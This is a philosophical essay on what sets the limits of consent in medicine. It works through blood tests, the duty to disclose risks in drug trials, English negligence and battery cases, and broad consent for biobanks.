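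Millum and Bromwich draw on the philosopher H. P. Grice, who explained how people convey more than their words literally mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them, and so is giving as much information as they need and keeping to what is relevant. A doctor who said "a needle" just before a biopsy and meant a gramophone needle would be doing neither, so Vincent can safely assume that his doctor means a medical one. Jennifer Saul, another philosopher, added that a speaker may try to imply something that her listener misses, or the listener may take her to imply something she never meant. She communicates only what she meant and her listener understood her to mean.

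The result of Vincent's consent then depends on what each of them had in mind.

| What Dr Al-Bishi meant | What Vincent took her to mean | What Vincent permitted |
|---|---|---|
| A gun needle | Any medical needle | The gun needle |
| Any medical needle | A hypodermic needle | A hypodermic needle only |
| A gun needle | A hypodermic needle | Nothing |

This explains neatly how a vague word can have definite limits, but it is hard to know which row describes Vincent. He was picturing a hypodermic needle, but Millum and Bromwich deny that this settles the limits of his consent. They point out that if he saw a gun needle on a tray, he might be horrified by its size and still agree that it was a medical needle. But this shows only that he would apply the label to it, not that he took Dr Al-Bishi to be asking about everything the label covers. He may have had no definite view about how general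 her question was, in which case the limits of his consent would be indefinite too. She could have avoided the problem by telling him that the needle was much bigger than usual.

### Intentions, communication or evidence

Dougherty's 2021 book, which has the same title as Manson's chapter, *The Scope of Consent*, compares three accounts of what fixes the limits.

On the intention account, consent covers exactly the actions that the person giving it intends to permit. The chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle* presents the main argument for it, which is that there is little value in controlling whether one consents without also controlling what one consents to. Hurd defends the related view that consent itself is a state of mind. If it required an outward sign, someone who could neither speak nor move could not make anybody's touch permissible, which seems cruel. Hurd also discusses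 an 1891 case in which a woman joined a line of immigrants getting smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm without realising that she was about to get an injection. According to Hurd, the doctor had an excuse because he could not have known, but he still violated her rights, since she never chose the injection.

On the communication account, the consent-giver has to intend to permit the action, and the consent-receiver also has to interpret her correctly. The reason, according to Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, is that consent is supposed to give people control over how others treat them, and they don't really have this control if the others are not acting on what they consented to.

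Dougherty rejects both accounts because both make the consent-giver's intention necessary. Woodard illustrates the objection with a woman who lends a friend her summer home and says, "Please, bring your dog!" She thinks the dog is a golden retriever, but it is a Labrador. Intuitively, the friend may still bring it. A defender of the intention account can agree, since the owner presumably intended to let the friend bring whatever dog she had. The case is harder for that account if the owner privately meant to exclude Labradors. Woodard reports that the friend still seems to have permission, because what the owner said publicly outweighs what she privately meant.

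On Dougherty's evidential account, an action is within the scope of consent if the evidence sufficiently supports the view that the consent-giver meant her words or behaviour to cover it. This evidence includes what is available to the consent-receiver and what he would learn by making the inquiries he ought to make. Conventions, earlier conversations and what he knows about her all count. How much evidence he needs depends partly on what would happen if he were wrong, so a surgeon generally needs more than a house guest.

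Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects that Dougherty's account confuses consent with evidence of consent. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and her doctor isn't sure she understood him. On Dougherty's account, the biopsy is outside her consent. If the doctor then learns more about how she speaks and becomes confident that she did mean the biopsy, it falls within her consent, although she has done nothing new. Ichikawa thinks it more natural to say that she had consented all along and that the doctor had a separate duty to check. If he had gone ahead without checking, he would have been careless with her rights but would not have assaulted her.

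Ichikawa's distinction is persuasive, and it also gives the intention account some support. As Woodard notes, a defender of that account can deny that there was consent in Dougherty's examples and add that the other person was blameless. This reply works well for the doctor in the vaccination line, but less well for the friend with the Labrador, who did exactly what the owner asked and does not seem to need an excuse.

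We can't choose between the accounts by looking at the operation on Mohr's left ear, because she intended to permit surgery on the right ear, she and Williams both understood this, and all the evidence supported it. Even on the evidential account, Davis's silence would have counted for little, because he had no authority to speak for her.

### The unspoken phobia

Manson changes the Scottish syringe example to distinguish the accounts. The patient now has a phobia of Scottish things and can't bear the thought of one touching her skin. If she tells the nurse this, he must not use a Scottish syringe. Nobody has a general duty to avoid Scottish equipment, but she has given him a duty to do so by restricting what she permits. If he doesn't know where his syringe comes from, he ought to find out. He can also try to change her mind by pointing out that Scottish syringes are like any others.

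But suppose she says nothing, although she could easily have mentioned it, and he uses a Scottish syringe.

On the intention account, he wrongs her because she didn't intend to permit this, though he is probably not to blame. On the communication account, the answer depends on what the two of them have to communicate. If they only have to understand his request in the same way, as Millum and Bromwich suggest, he has done nothing wrong. He asked to take her blood with an ordinary needle, she understood him, and a Scottish needle is an ordinary needle. But on the version Woodard describes, he wrongs her, because he also has to be right about what she intends to permit, and he isn't.

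On the evidential account, he does not wrong her. All his evidence suggests that any clean syringe will do, and no reasonable standard of care would require him to ask patients whether they have a phobia involving Scotland. He would wrong her if the phobia were in her medical notes and he ought to have read them.

The view that he does her no wrong seems more plausible. Manson compares the patient to someone who promises to help clean a friend's car and silently adds, "but only if there is a total eclipse of the sun here today." Manson doesn't treat this comparison as conclusive, but most people would say that the promise was the one spoken aloud. Millum and Bromwich describe a similar case, in which a man joins a drug trial without knowing that the lead investigator has a bushy beard. Beards make him extremely anxious, and he would have refused if he had known. Millum and Bromwich think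 his consent is clearly valid, because his doctor had no reason to suppose that the beard mattered to him.

The comparison with promising depends on the patient being free to speak. Manson specifies that she did not stay silent out of deference to authority. But O'Neill points out that real patients are often weak, distressed and surrounded by knowledgeable people they don't want to offend. A restriction that a patient was too intimidated to mention has a better claim to respect than one she didn't bother to mention.

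The evidential account is less plausible when an objection is common. Ichikawa imagines a doctor with a foreign medical degree who works among xenophobic patients. Any of them might be unwilling to let a foreign-trained doctor operate, so the evidence doesn't sufficiently support interpreting a particular patient's consent as covering him. On this account, unless he asks her specifically, his operation is outside her consent and therefore an assault, even if she has no such prejudice. This is very hard to believe. It seems better to let what the patient says, understood in context, set the limits of her consent, and to treat any duty to check as separate.

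### Conditions on a waiver

When the patient tells the nurse that he may take her blood but not with a Scottish syringe, she limits what she waives, and he may still use an English one. *Conditional Consent* (Chadha, 2021) argues that people can also make the waiver itself conditional. In its example, Aliyah tells Beau on Monday that he may come into her apartment on Friday, provided that he visits his mother on Wednesday. If Beau doesn't visit his mother, Aliyah has not waived anything.

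Whether this can be treated as another limit on what Aliyah waives depends on which rights she has. She would waive her right against Beau's entering after a visit to his mother, and keep her right against his entering without one. But nobody can waive a right that she doesn't have, and it is debatable whether Aliyah has a separate right concerning this combination of events. Some philosophers think that a right against one thing automatically includes a right against that thing combined with anything else. Others think that people have a right only to what they can reasonably demand. Aliyah can reasonably demand that Beau stay out of her apartment, but arguably not that he visit his mother as well. She can clearly still make the visit a condition of letting him in, so on the second view the condition has to apply to the waiver itself.

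Orders seem to work the same way. Chadha considers a doctor who tells a nurse, "If the patient is alive in the morning, change the bandages." If this were an unconditional order to make sure that either the nurse changes the bandages or the patient is not alive, the nurse could obey it by killing the patient. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington avoids this result by saying that if the patient dies, the doctor has not given an order.

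In the English case of *Linekar*, a prostitute agreed to sex on condition that the man pay her £25 afterwards, and he left without paying. The court held that her consent was legally valid. Chadha argues that the man acted without morally valid consent, just as he would have if she had insisted on a condom and he had not worn one. But the reasons differ, because the condom is part of what she permits him to do, whereas the payment seems to be a condition of her permitting anything. Chadha suggests that the law could reflect this difference by using different offences.

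Conditions about later events raise a difficulty for the waiver model, because whether the man had permission depends on what he did afterwards. Nobody could have known at the time whether he had it, unless perhaps they knew he never meant to pay. Chadha also leaves open whether a person can make her consent depend on anything at all, such as Beau murdering his mother.

### Settled norms and a shared idea of the act

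This account works well for blood tests because almost everyone knows what a blood test is and agrees that it is wrong to pierce a person's skin without her consent. If either condition is missing, the limits of a waiver are much less clear.

Suppose first that the norms are unsettled. Manson remarks that taking blood is not wrong in itself, since someone might scrape 20,000-year-old blood off a cave wall. A nurse needs a patient's consent because he has to pierce her skin to draw the blood. That reason no longer applies once the blood is in a tube, and people disagree about what duties a laboratory owes her if it wants to test the blood for something else. She has nothing to waive unless the laboratory owes her a duty, and even then she may not have waived it by holding out her arm. Her intentions can't settle whether the duty exists, because they determine only which of her existing rights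 she waives.

The two people may also have different ideas of the act even when the norms are clear. Millum and Bromwich imagine a patient whose doctor asks, "May I draw your blood?" He says yes because he believes she is an artist who wants to sketch it. She has a duty not to put a needle in his arm, and he hasn't released her from it because he doesn't know she is proposing to use one.

Custom also sets most of the unstated limits of a waiver. When a patient says "yes" to a blood test, the nurse knows that he may take a small amount of blood, from her arm, at this appointment, because that is how blood tests normally go. If he proposed something that neither of them had heard of, custom would set no limits on her "yes", and they would have to agree on them before he began.

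## A drug trial: unknown risks and withheld risks

In a trial of a new drug, the act is usually easy to describe, because the volunteer swallows a pill or has an injection. But nobody can fully describe the drug's effects on him beforehand, since the purpose of the trial is to discover them. The consent form lists the risks the researchers know about and usually adds that there may be others.

This makes a drug trial a good test of the strict version of the waiver model, in which disclosure affects the validity of consent only by determining which rights the volunteer waives. If the strict version is correct, two competent volunteers who hear the same words, understand them equally well and freely agree to take the same drug must give equally valid consent. Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum describe a pair of cases in which this seems false.

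### Risks A, B, C and D

Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, imagine an experimental drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first case, the researcher knows about A and B, but nobody yet knows about C or D, so she hasn't been careless. She tells the volunteer about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks. He understands everything she says and agrees to take the drug.

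In the second case, the researcher also knows about C but withholds it. She tells her volunteer exactly what the first researcher said, and he too understands it and agrees.

The first volunteer's consent seems valid, since otherwise hardly anybody could join a trial, but the second volunteer's consent seems invalid. Yet both are competent, nobody has threatened either of them, they believe the same things about the drug, and they permit the same act. Neither knows about D, because nobody tells them. The only difference is that the second researcher knows something relevant and doesn't say it.

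This is a problem for the strict version, because it is hard to see how a fact the researcher keeps to herself could change what the volunteer waives. It is also a problem for the disclosure model, on which information matters because it lets the volunteer choose in light of the facts. Neither volunteer has heard of C, so the second is no less able to do that than the first.

If a volunteer had to understand everything relevant to his interests or his decision, nobody could consent to research, because even the researchers don't know all of this. A defender of the disclosure model could instead require the volunteer to understand only the relevant facts that the researcher knows. This gives the right answer in both cases, but Bromwich and Millum object that it no longer explains anything. C is equally dangerous to the volunteer whether or not the researcher has heard of it, so the defender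 still has to explain why her knowledge should determine how much he needs to understand.

Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, consider one more standard, on which the volunteer must understand whatever he could have found out. If an acquaintance of his had just read an unpublished study that reveals C, he could have learned about C. It would be strange if this made his consent invalid when neither he nor the researcher knew the study existed.

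### Control over the volunteer's decision

On Bromwich and Millum's own account, the second researcher illegitimately controls the volunteer's decision. He is entitled to decide for himself whether to take the drug, but she has chosen which facts he will consider.

Threats are the most obvious way to control someone's decision, but lies can work just as well. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, compare two ways Yadira could get fifty dollars out of Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him online. Or, knowing that he worries about refugees, she could pretend to be collecting for refugee children and keep the money. He would pay willingly in the second case, but she would have controlled him just as surely, and she has no more right to lie to him than to threaten him.

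On this account, a researcher must tell a volunteer a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to his decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. Millum and Bromwich added the last condition in 2021, and it probably helps with an objection they discussed in 2013. In that objection, a man whose partner was unfaithful asks whether anyone running the trial has committed adultery, because he refuses to support such people. The answer is relevant to his decision, but the researchers are entitled to keep their marriages private. Their earlier solution was that the researcher may decline to answer if she says that she is declining, and the man can then decide whether to join without knowing.

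A doctor can also control someone's decision without saying anything false. A lumbar puncture, in which a doctor puts a needle into the lower back, causes a headache in up to a third of patients. Patients expect to hear about side effects that are common and unpleasant, so a doctor who lists the other risks and leaves out the headache implies that the procedure doesn't cause one. She can even mention every risk and still leave the patient uninformed, for example by explaining them in English when she knows he speaks only Spanish.

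She doesn't have to mean any harm, either. In 1963, three researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to find out how quickly a weakened body would reject foreign cells. The doctor who obtained most of the consents described the injection as a skin test for immunity or resistance, and said it would cause a lump that would disappear within a few weeks. He didn't say that it was an experiment or that the cells were cancerous. The researchers thought the word "cancer" would frighten the patients for no good reason, since the body would reject the cells because they were foreign. But Bromwich and Millum point out that this worry is evidence that the researchers expected the word to matter to the patients' decision.

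The strict version can perhaps handle the Brooklyn case. Its defender could say that the patients permitted a skin test, not an injection of cancer cells. This reply is harder to make about C, because C is a risk of the drug that the volunteer agreed to take.

Withholding a fact doesn't always give the researcher control. If the second volunteer would have joined even after hearing about C, the researcher has treated him disrespectfully, but his consent may still be valid. On Bromwich and Millum's account, deception invalidates consent if it hides what philosophers call a deal-breaker, a fact that would have led the person to refuse, and if the deceiver had reason to think the person would refuse.

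*How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex* (Manson, 2017) defends a more lenient theory against its critics, on which deception invalidates consent only if it hides a strong deal-breaker. In one example, a man dyes his hair because the woman he is pursuing doesn't want to sleep with older men. She likes him so much that she might easily have changed her mind about age if she had known the truth, so on the lenient theory her consent may still be valid. But if a devout woman would rather die than sleep with someone of another faith, a lie about religion would invalidate her consent. Bromwich and Millum reply that the first woman would not be comforted to hear that she might easily not have minded, because she did mind and he deceived her. Their reply seems right, but the dispute may matter less in medicine, since a hidden risk of paralysis would be a strong deal-breaker for most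 people.

### What patients in cancer trials understood

If disclosure protects volunteers from control, it can do so even when they don't understand everything they are told, which is common. Joffe and colleagues (2001), in *Quality of informed consent in cancer clinical trials*, sent a questionnaire to 287 adults who had recently joined cancer trials at three affiliated US institutions, and 207 replied. Millum and Bromwich report that 29 per cent wrongly agreed that the treatment in their trial had already been proven to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40 per cent weren't sure. They also report that 64 per cent did not recognise that being in a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

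These figures don't measure how well the doctors explained the trials. The patients also answered after enrolling, so some may have understood at the time and later forgotten. But the figures pose a problem for the view that researchers disclose facts because volunteers must understand all of them. On that view, disclosure failed at its only purpose for most of these patients, and the trials should not have gone ahead as they did. Millum and Bromwich observe that hardly anyone reacts to such findings this way.

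They also describe a 2019 study in which Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked a panel of experts to agree on what people must understand before they give samples for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants didn't understand all of it, even after going over it again. For several items, more than 30 per cent of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who had failed to understand them. Some experts wondered whether researchers might have to tell people more than people have to understand.

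The experts may simply have lowered their standards to keep research going. But their reluctance makes sense if disclosure exists partly to keep others from controlling a patient's decision. A patient who has had a fair chance to learn that a treatment is unproven has made her own decision, even if she still wrongly believes it is the best one available.

This doesn't excuse researchers who ignore the surveys. Volunteers commonly confuse a trial with treatment that a doctor has chosen for their own benefit, a mistake known as the therapeutic misconception. In one of Bromwich and Millum's examples, Dr Singh hears about this at a conference and goes on recruiting patients as before. Knowing that many of them will misunderstand her gives her a power over their decisions that she didn't previously have. Bromwich and Millum conclude that she isn't properly doing her duty to disclose.

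Disclosure is also meant to help people choose well. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who has severe epilepsy and is about to join an early trial of a brain implant. He stares out of the window during the explanation and barely looks at the form. He knows that surgeons will open his skull, so on their account his consent can be valid. But they think it would be wrong to enrol him without making sure he understands the dangers, because he has so much at stake. They would ask less of the researcher in a study with very low risks.

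### The duty to help someone choose

Dougherty thinks Bromwich and Millum overemphasize control. Suppose a researcher doesn't hand out information sheets because she believes nobody reads them. She has failed in her duty to inform the volunteers, but she is hardly controlling them. Dougherty compares her to a professor who writes a sloppy course description. He isn't controlling his students either, but they can reasonably complain that his carelessness affected their choices.

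Dougherty's alternative starts from an example by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian takes a shortcut through the site and gets hurt. Whether the officials can blame her depends both on what she was thinking when she chose the shortcut and on whether they took reasonable precautions and warned people. The officials had a duty to put her in a good enough position to choose, and if she walked in because they neglected that duty, they can't appeal to her choice to justify what happened.

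The same principle applies to consent. If a doctor doesn't tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile, and he signs only because he doesn't know, the doctor can't rely on his signature. The principle also covers some forms of coercion and impaired capacity. An officer can't rely on an innocent prisoner's consent to join a study if he got it by threatening him, and a doctor can't rely on a patient's consent to an operation if the patient agreed because the doctor's sedative made him careless about risks.

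Dougherty uses two cases to show how far the duty to disclose extends. In 1900, a researcher gives a patient a radium enema after telling him about every risk the researcher knows of. Nobody has yet discovered that the radiation is dangerous. In 2000, another researcher knows the radiation is dangerous but gives a patient a radium enema without telling him. Only the second researcher has broken a duty, because nobody could reasonably expect the first to disclose an undiscovered danger. So only the second patient can complain that he agreed because of the researcher's failure.

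These cases have the same structure as Bromwich and Millum's pair, and both theories can explain them. The theories disagree about careless researchers. Bromwich and Millum describe a researcher who discloses risks A, B and C but has never heard of D, although medical journals have widely reported it and most of her colleagues know about it. She can't control the volunteer by withholding a fact she doesn't know, so they conclude that his consent may be valid. In their view, she has broken a separate professional duty to keep up with her field. They make an exception for a researcher who deliberately avoids finding out.

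Dougherty holds that a researcher has to disclose what she can reasonably be expected to know. If the volunteer agreed because she hadn't done the reading and so didn't warn him, his consent is invalid. This view seems more plausible. If a researcher in 2000 had somehow never heard that radium is dangerous, it is hard to believe that he would have permission to give the enema when a colleague who knew of the danger and hid it would not, since both patients should have had the same warning.

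Breaking a duty to disclose doesn't always affect consent. Dougherty imagines a political candidate who illegally hides a donation from the Illuminati Foundation. A neighbour invites him to dinner, but wouldn't have if she had known about the money. The candidate has done wrong, but he isn't trespassing, because the duty to declare donations exists to serve the public, not to help her choose her guests. Researchers likewise have to declare their funding partly to maintain public trust. If a researcher fails to declare it, a volunteer's consent may still be valid, unless the funding also matters to the volunteer's decision, as it might if he wants nothing to do with tobacco companies.

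### The refugee and the medic

Dougherty also thinks that consent can be invalid even when nobody has withheld information. In one example, mortar fire has partly destroyed a shelter and trapped a refugee. A medic could pull him out now, with a 50 per cent risk of paralysing him. She could wait for engineers, who would get him out safely, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the shelter will collapse first and kill him. Or she could prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush his foot. They share no language, but the medic conveys with gestures that she could move him, and he gives her a thumbs-up.

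The medic has explained everything she can, but Dougherty holds that the refugee's thumbs-up doesn't justify moving him, because he doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. To give valid consent, a person has to be in a good enough position to choose, even if the other person can do nothing to improve that position. Dougherty argues that if ignorant consent always counted, rights would protect people too little, but if the standard were too high, people would miss out on valuable dealings with each other.

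The medic should therefore do what is best for the refugee, as she would if he were unconscious. Dougherty thinks a refusal can have moral force when consent would not, so a thumbs-down might still make it harder to justify moving him.

A defender of the strict version can accept this verdict and explain it differently. The refugee has a right that the medic not move him, and arguably a separate right that she not expose him to a 50 per cent risk of paralysis. He waived the first with his thumbs-up but couldn't have waived the second, because he didn't know that what she proposed was so dangerous. On this view, his ignorance matters because it means she still has a duty not to expose him to that risk.

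Dougherty's principle applies only if the person relying on the consent knows that the consenter was in too poor a position to choose. The medic knows this about the refugee. The patient in 1900 was also ignorant of a major risk, but he is not a counterexample, because the researcher doesn't know that his patient is missing any information. Dougherty's principle, like the duty to disclose, therefore depends partly on what the consent-receiver knows.

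### Accepting a risk without knowing what it is

Some patients try hard to understand a risk but can't. Dougherty thinks they can often accept it anyway. This may sound impossible, because it is hard to see how someone could accept a danger she can't have in mind. Rugby players can accept the risk of brain damage because they know that concussions cause it, but a novice diver who doesn't know that pressure increases with depth can't have the dangers of pressure in mind.

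Dougherty replies that she can know that a danger exists, and roughly how likely and how bad it is, without knowing what it is. A doctor who can't get a patient to understand an operation's side effects can still tell her that she will probably have some and that they will be minor. If she decides to go ahead on that basis, she takes responsibility for not knowing the details. The refugee can't do this, because he doesn't know how dangerous it is to move him.

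The same reasoning works fairly well for risks that nobody can describe, such as C in the first case. The researcher can't tell the volunteer what C is, but she may be able to tell him how the drug affected animals and how many people have already taken it, which gives him some idea of how much danger to allow for. Telling him only that there may be unknown risks gives him much less, since that is true of almost any new drug. If she can't estimate how dangerous the drug is, she should say so, because he can take that into account too.

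Other outcomes are hard to grasp because people have to live through them to know what they are like. In 1989, Dodds and Jones argued that a woman can't give fully informed consent to surrogacy, because she can't know before the pregnancy how she will feel about giving up the child. But she can know that some surrogates become deeply attached to the baby, and how often surrogates regret their decision. That seems enough for her to accept the risk, even if she can't imagine the feeling.

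It is less clear that people can permit an act without knowing what it is. In another of Dougherty's examples, Taylor asks to do something to Cameron as a surprise, and Cameron agrees. If Taylor then punches him, Cameron can fairly object that he permitted only the kinds of surprise he had in mind. The case is harder if Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm so that his fingers curl up by themselves, which Cameron didn't know was possible. Dougherty leans towards thinking that Cameron can't strictly have consented to this, though Taylor may still be allowed to do it because Cameron wanted a new experience. Most drug trials don't raise this difficulty, because the volunteer knows that he is taking a drug.

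### Hiding a risk as a separate wrong

The strict version can account for the original pair of cases by how the volunteer understands "unknown risks". When the researcher says there may be unknown risks, he takes her to mean risks unknown to her, so he waives his right against her exposing him to A, B, and anything she doesn't know about. This includes C in the first case but not in the second, where she knows about C and so exposes him to a risk he never accepted. On this view, disclosure again only determines what he waived.

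This is a good answer, but it covers only risks. Suppose the volunteer asks whether a tobacco company is paying for the trial, and the researcher falsely says no. Her lie doesn't put him in danger, and she has no general duty to avoid tobacco funding for the drugs she gives people. He could have made his consent conditional on the answer, but he may just have asked, believed her and signed. If his consent is invalid, the natural explanation is that she got it by deceiving him.

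The other possible answer is that the second volunteer's consent is valid, because he knew what he was taking and let the researcher give it to him. On this view, she wronged him by hiding C, perhaps seriously, but not by giving him the drug.

Consent that depends on a mistake is often still valid. In an example of Manson's, a woman keeps seeing a man called Bob walking the streets at night in thin clothes. She assumes that he is homeless and leaves him a parcel of warm clothes with a note telling him to help himself. Bob is actually a well-paid professor. He doesn't wrong her by taking the clothes, although she would not have left them if she had known. If she had instead put up a sign offering free clothes to the homeless, he would have wronged her by taking them, because her permission would not have covered him. The second volunteer's consent is more like the note to Bob, since the volunteer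 permitted this researcher to give him this drug.

English law separates these wrongs in much the same way. A doctor who operates without valid consent commits battery, while one who has consent but carelessly fails to mention a risk may be liable for negligence. In *Chatterton v Gerson*, decided around 1980, a woman had an operation to relieve severe pain. The doctor performed it competently, but it permanently damaged her leg. She sued for both battery and negligence because nobody had warned her. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Chatterton v Gerson*, both claims failed. Her consent was real because she knew in broad terms what the procedure was. To win in negligence, she also had to prove that she would have refused the operation if properly warned. In *Afshar v Chester* in 2002, the Court of Appeal likewise held that a surgeon's failure to warn a patient of a risk did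 not undo her consent but did make him liable in negligence.

The UK Supreme Court strengthened the duty to warn in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a Scottish appeal that English courts also follow. Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* explains that a doctor had not told a pregnant woman about a 9–10 per cent risk of a serious complication during birth. Most women told of the risk chose a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interests. The complication happened. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. But the claim is still one for negligence, and the patient must have suffered damage from the undisclosed risk, according to a passage of the judgment in Dignity in Care's *New Rules of Consent*.

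So far the law fits the defender's answer, but *Chatterton* also contains an exception that doesn't. If a doctor withholds information in bad faith, the fraud invalidates the patient's consent. Health Education England (2021) tells trainee GPs that claims of this kind are extremely rare. One of its examples is *Potts*, in which a woman agreed to a rubella vaccination without knowing that she would also get a long-acting contraceptive. The strict version can explain why this was battery, because she never permitted anyone to give her a contraceptive. *Appleton v Garrett*, in which a dentist did unnecessary work on healthy teeth for money, is harder for it to explain. His patients knew roughly what he was doing, but not that they didn't need it, and the court still held that they hadn't consented. A researcher who hides C to avoid losing volunteers seems very similar to the dentist.

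The requirement of damage also creates a problem for the defender. Suppose the second volunteer takes the drug for months, C never happens, and he then learns that the researcher had known about it. He has no claim in negligence because he was not harmed. But he would surely complain that she had no right to give him the drug, and she could hardly answer that he had agreed to it.

The defender presumably accepts that the motorbike owner who signed under a death threat permitted nothing. The defender then also has to explain why a threat can undo a waiver but a deliberate deception can't, when both take the decision away from the person entitled to make it.

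The strict version therefore seems wrong about disclosure. What the researcher says helps determine what the volunteer waives, but the waiver releases her from her duty only if she also deals with him honestly. This doesn't refute the waiver model itself, and the defender is still right about many lesser failures. A doctor who forgets to mention a rare side effect that wouldn't have changed the patient's mind has been careless, but she hasn't operated without consent.

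The doctor in *Montgomery* is harder to classify. She knew about the risk, expected it to affect her patients' decisions, and didn't tell them, for what she thought was their own good. On Bromwich and Millum's account, her silence is illegitimate control, which invalidates any consent the patient would have refused if told of the risk. The courts may have practical reasons not to treat a well-meaning doctor's silence as battery, but her good intentions don't seem to make the patient's consent any more valid.

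## A biobank: agreeing to research not yet designed

Someone who gives blood to a biobank knows less than a volunteer in a drug trial, who knows what the researchers will do to him even if nobody knows how the drug will affect him. A biobank stores biological samples, such as blood and tissue, and information about the people they came from, which many researchers can use over many years. The donor knows that a nurse will take her blood, but nobody can tell her everything that researchers will do with it, because they haven't designed most of the studies yet.

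Researchers normally have to tell people what a study is for, who is running it and what risks it carries. Manson points out in *The ethics of biobanking* (2019) that a biobank can't say any of this about its future studies when it collects a sample. Planning further ahead can't easily solve the problem, because a biobank's value lies largely in letting scientists use the same samples to study new questions.

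### Study-specific, broad and blanket consent

The most cautious solution is study-specific consent, in which the biobank asks each donor again before every new project. This is expensive, and donors who move house can be hard to find. Manson adds that people who get repeated requests may start agreeing out of habit.

With broad consent, the donor agrees once to a described class of future uses, before anyone knows what the specific uses will be. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* describes the usual arrangement. The biobank tells donors about its overall aims and how it is run. It can then reuse their samples without asking again if the new study fits what they agreed to and meets other requirements, such as approval by an ethics committee. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* defines blanket consent as a single consent to unrestricted future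 uses.

People don't use these labels consistently. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, writes that donors to UK Biobank give "blanket consent" for research, although limiting consent to research rules out many other uses. A template from Tarrant County College in Texas has "broad consent" in its title but comes close to having no limits. It asks donors to permit "medical, scientific and other research" and to let the biobank share their samples with universities, hospitals, drug companies, biotechnology companies "and others", a phrase that seems to exclude nobody.

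### Permitting a class of uses

A donor can waive only duties that somebody owes her, and it was unclear in the blood test case whether a laboratory owes a patient anything once her blood is in a tube. Manson thinks it does. A clinician who takes blood to diagnose a patient may not use it in a work of modern art or sell it online to people who like drinking blood, because, he says, a person's right over what is in her body includes the power to let others take it only for some purposes. She also has a right to privacy, which covers both who sees information about her and what people do with it. Manson doesn't have to make the much more disputed claim that she owns her blood sample.

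If donors have these rights, they can waive them for a whole class of uses. Manson argues in *The Scope of Consent* that this is no stranger than lending someone a car without knowing which way he will turn at each junction. All consent leaves some details open but has limits, and consent to research covers only what counts as research. So a biobank with broad consent may run a study nobody had imagined when the donor gave blood, but it may not sell her data or share it with the police or insurance companies.

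These exclusions are less clear than Manson suggests. Comparing a donor's DNA with blood from a crime scene plainly isn't research. But an insurance company might employ scientists to study which genes predict an early death, and it could reasonably call this research. Commercial use is also a matter of degree. Donors who would be appalled if their records were sold may be happy for a company to sell a drug developed with their samples, and they can't tell from the word "research" which of these to expect.

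Naming the exclusions people care about therefore helps. Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, tells donors to its biobank that it is "not possible" to use their samples for human cloning or embryonic stem cell research. That wording probably reassures them, but it describes what scientists can do rather than what the clinic will allow. A promise not to permit these uses would still protect donors if science made them possible.

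### Whether broad consent can be informed

Critics say broad consent is a pragmatic way to let research go ahead without telling donors about the risks and benefits of studies that nobody has planned yet. If informed consent requires a donor to know what each study involves, broad consent isn't informed.

Manson replies in *The biobank consent debate* that either kind of consent can be informed or uninformed. A donor who thinks her blood is going to a transfusion patient gives uninformed consent to research, however broad or narrow the form. But if the biobank has told her truthfully what kinds of researcher may use her sample and for what kinds of purpose, she knows what she is deciding about.

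The philosopher Mark Sheehan argued in 2011 that broad and study-specific consent are the same kind of consent, given to different kinds of choice, and that each choice needs its own information. A diner who orders the fish needs to know about the fish, while one who asks the chef to choose needs to know whether he is any good and whether he has heard about her nut allergy. If he serves her the fish, she hasn't made an uninformed decision about it, because she only decided to let him choose. A donor similarly lets other people decide, so she needs to know who they are and what rules they follow.

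This is convincing and fits easily with the waiver model, but it still sets a demanding standard for biobanks. A donor who knows only that her sample will help "medical research" knows very little about who will choose the studies.

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue in *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research* that broad consent goes out of date as research methods, purposes, types of data and oversight change. Suppose a donor agreed to "genetic research" in 1995, when she might have imagined a test for one faulty gene, and a laboratory now wants to read her whole genome. The words she agreed to seem to cover this, but custom sets many of the unstated limits of a waiver, and the customs of 1995 may not be a good guide to what she would allow now.

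Ploug and Holm propose meta-consent, in which each donor chooses how she wants to be asked. She might give blanket consent to publicly funded research on her non-genetic data, ask for a fresh request before any genetic study, and refuse commercial use. Manson objects that this would be expensive. If 30,000 donors chose fresh requests, each new study would depend on thousands of busy people clicking a button. He also denies that a biobank wrongs anybody by offering everyone the same terms, since a donor who dislikes them can decline to donate. He is probably right about that, but the biobank still has to work out, decades later, what the people who accepted its terms agreed to.

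### What the US rules require

Under the Common Rule, the US regulations on research with human subjects, researchers using stored samples could once either get study-specific consent or ask an institutional review board to waive the requirement. Maloy and Bass (2020), in *Understanding Broad Consent*, explain that a revision that took general effect in January 2019 added a third option, broad consent. Researchers can use broad consent only for storing identifiable samples and information and using them in secondary research, which is research on material originally collected for another purpose. They can't use it to enrol people in a drug trial.

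The form must tell the donor, among other things:

- what types of research may take place, with enough detail for a reasonable person to know what to expect
- which samples and information researchers might use, whether the biobank might share them, and with what types of institution
- how long the biobank may keep and use them, which can be indefinitely
- that it won't tell her about particular studies, if it won't, and that she might have refused some of them
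- that she may not get results that matter to her health
- whom to ask about her rights or about any harm

The consent form must also describe foreseeable risks and say that taking part is voluntary. Where relevant, it must say that somebody may profit from the samples and that the research might include sequencing the donor's whole genome. Researchers can't leave out any of the required elements.

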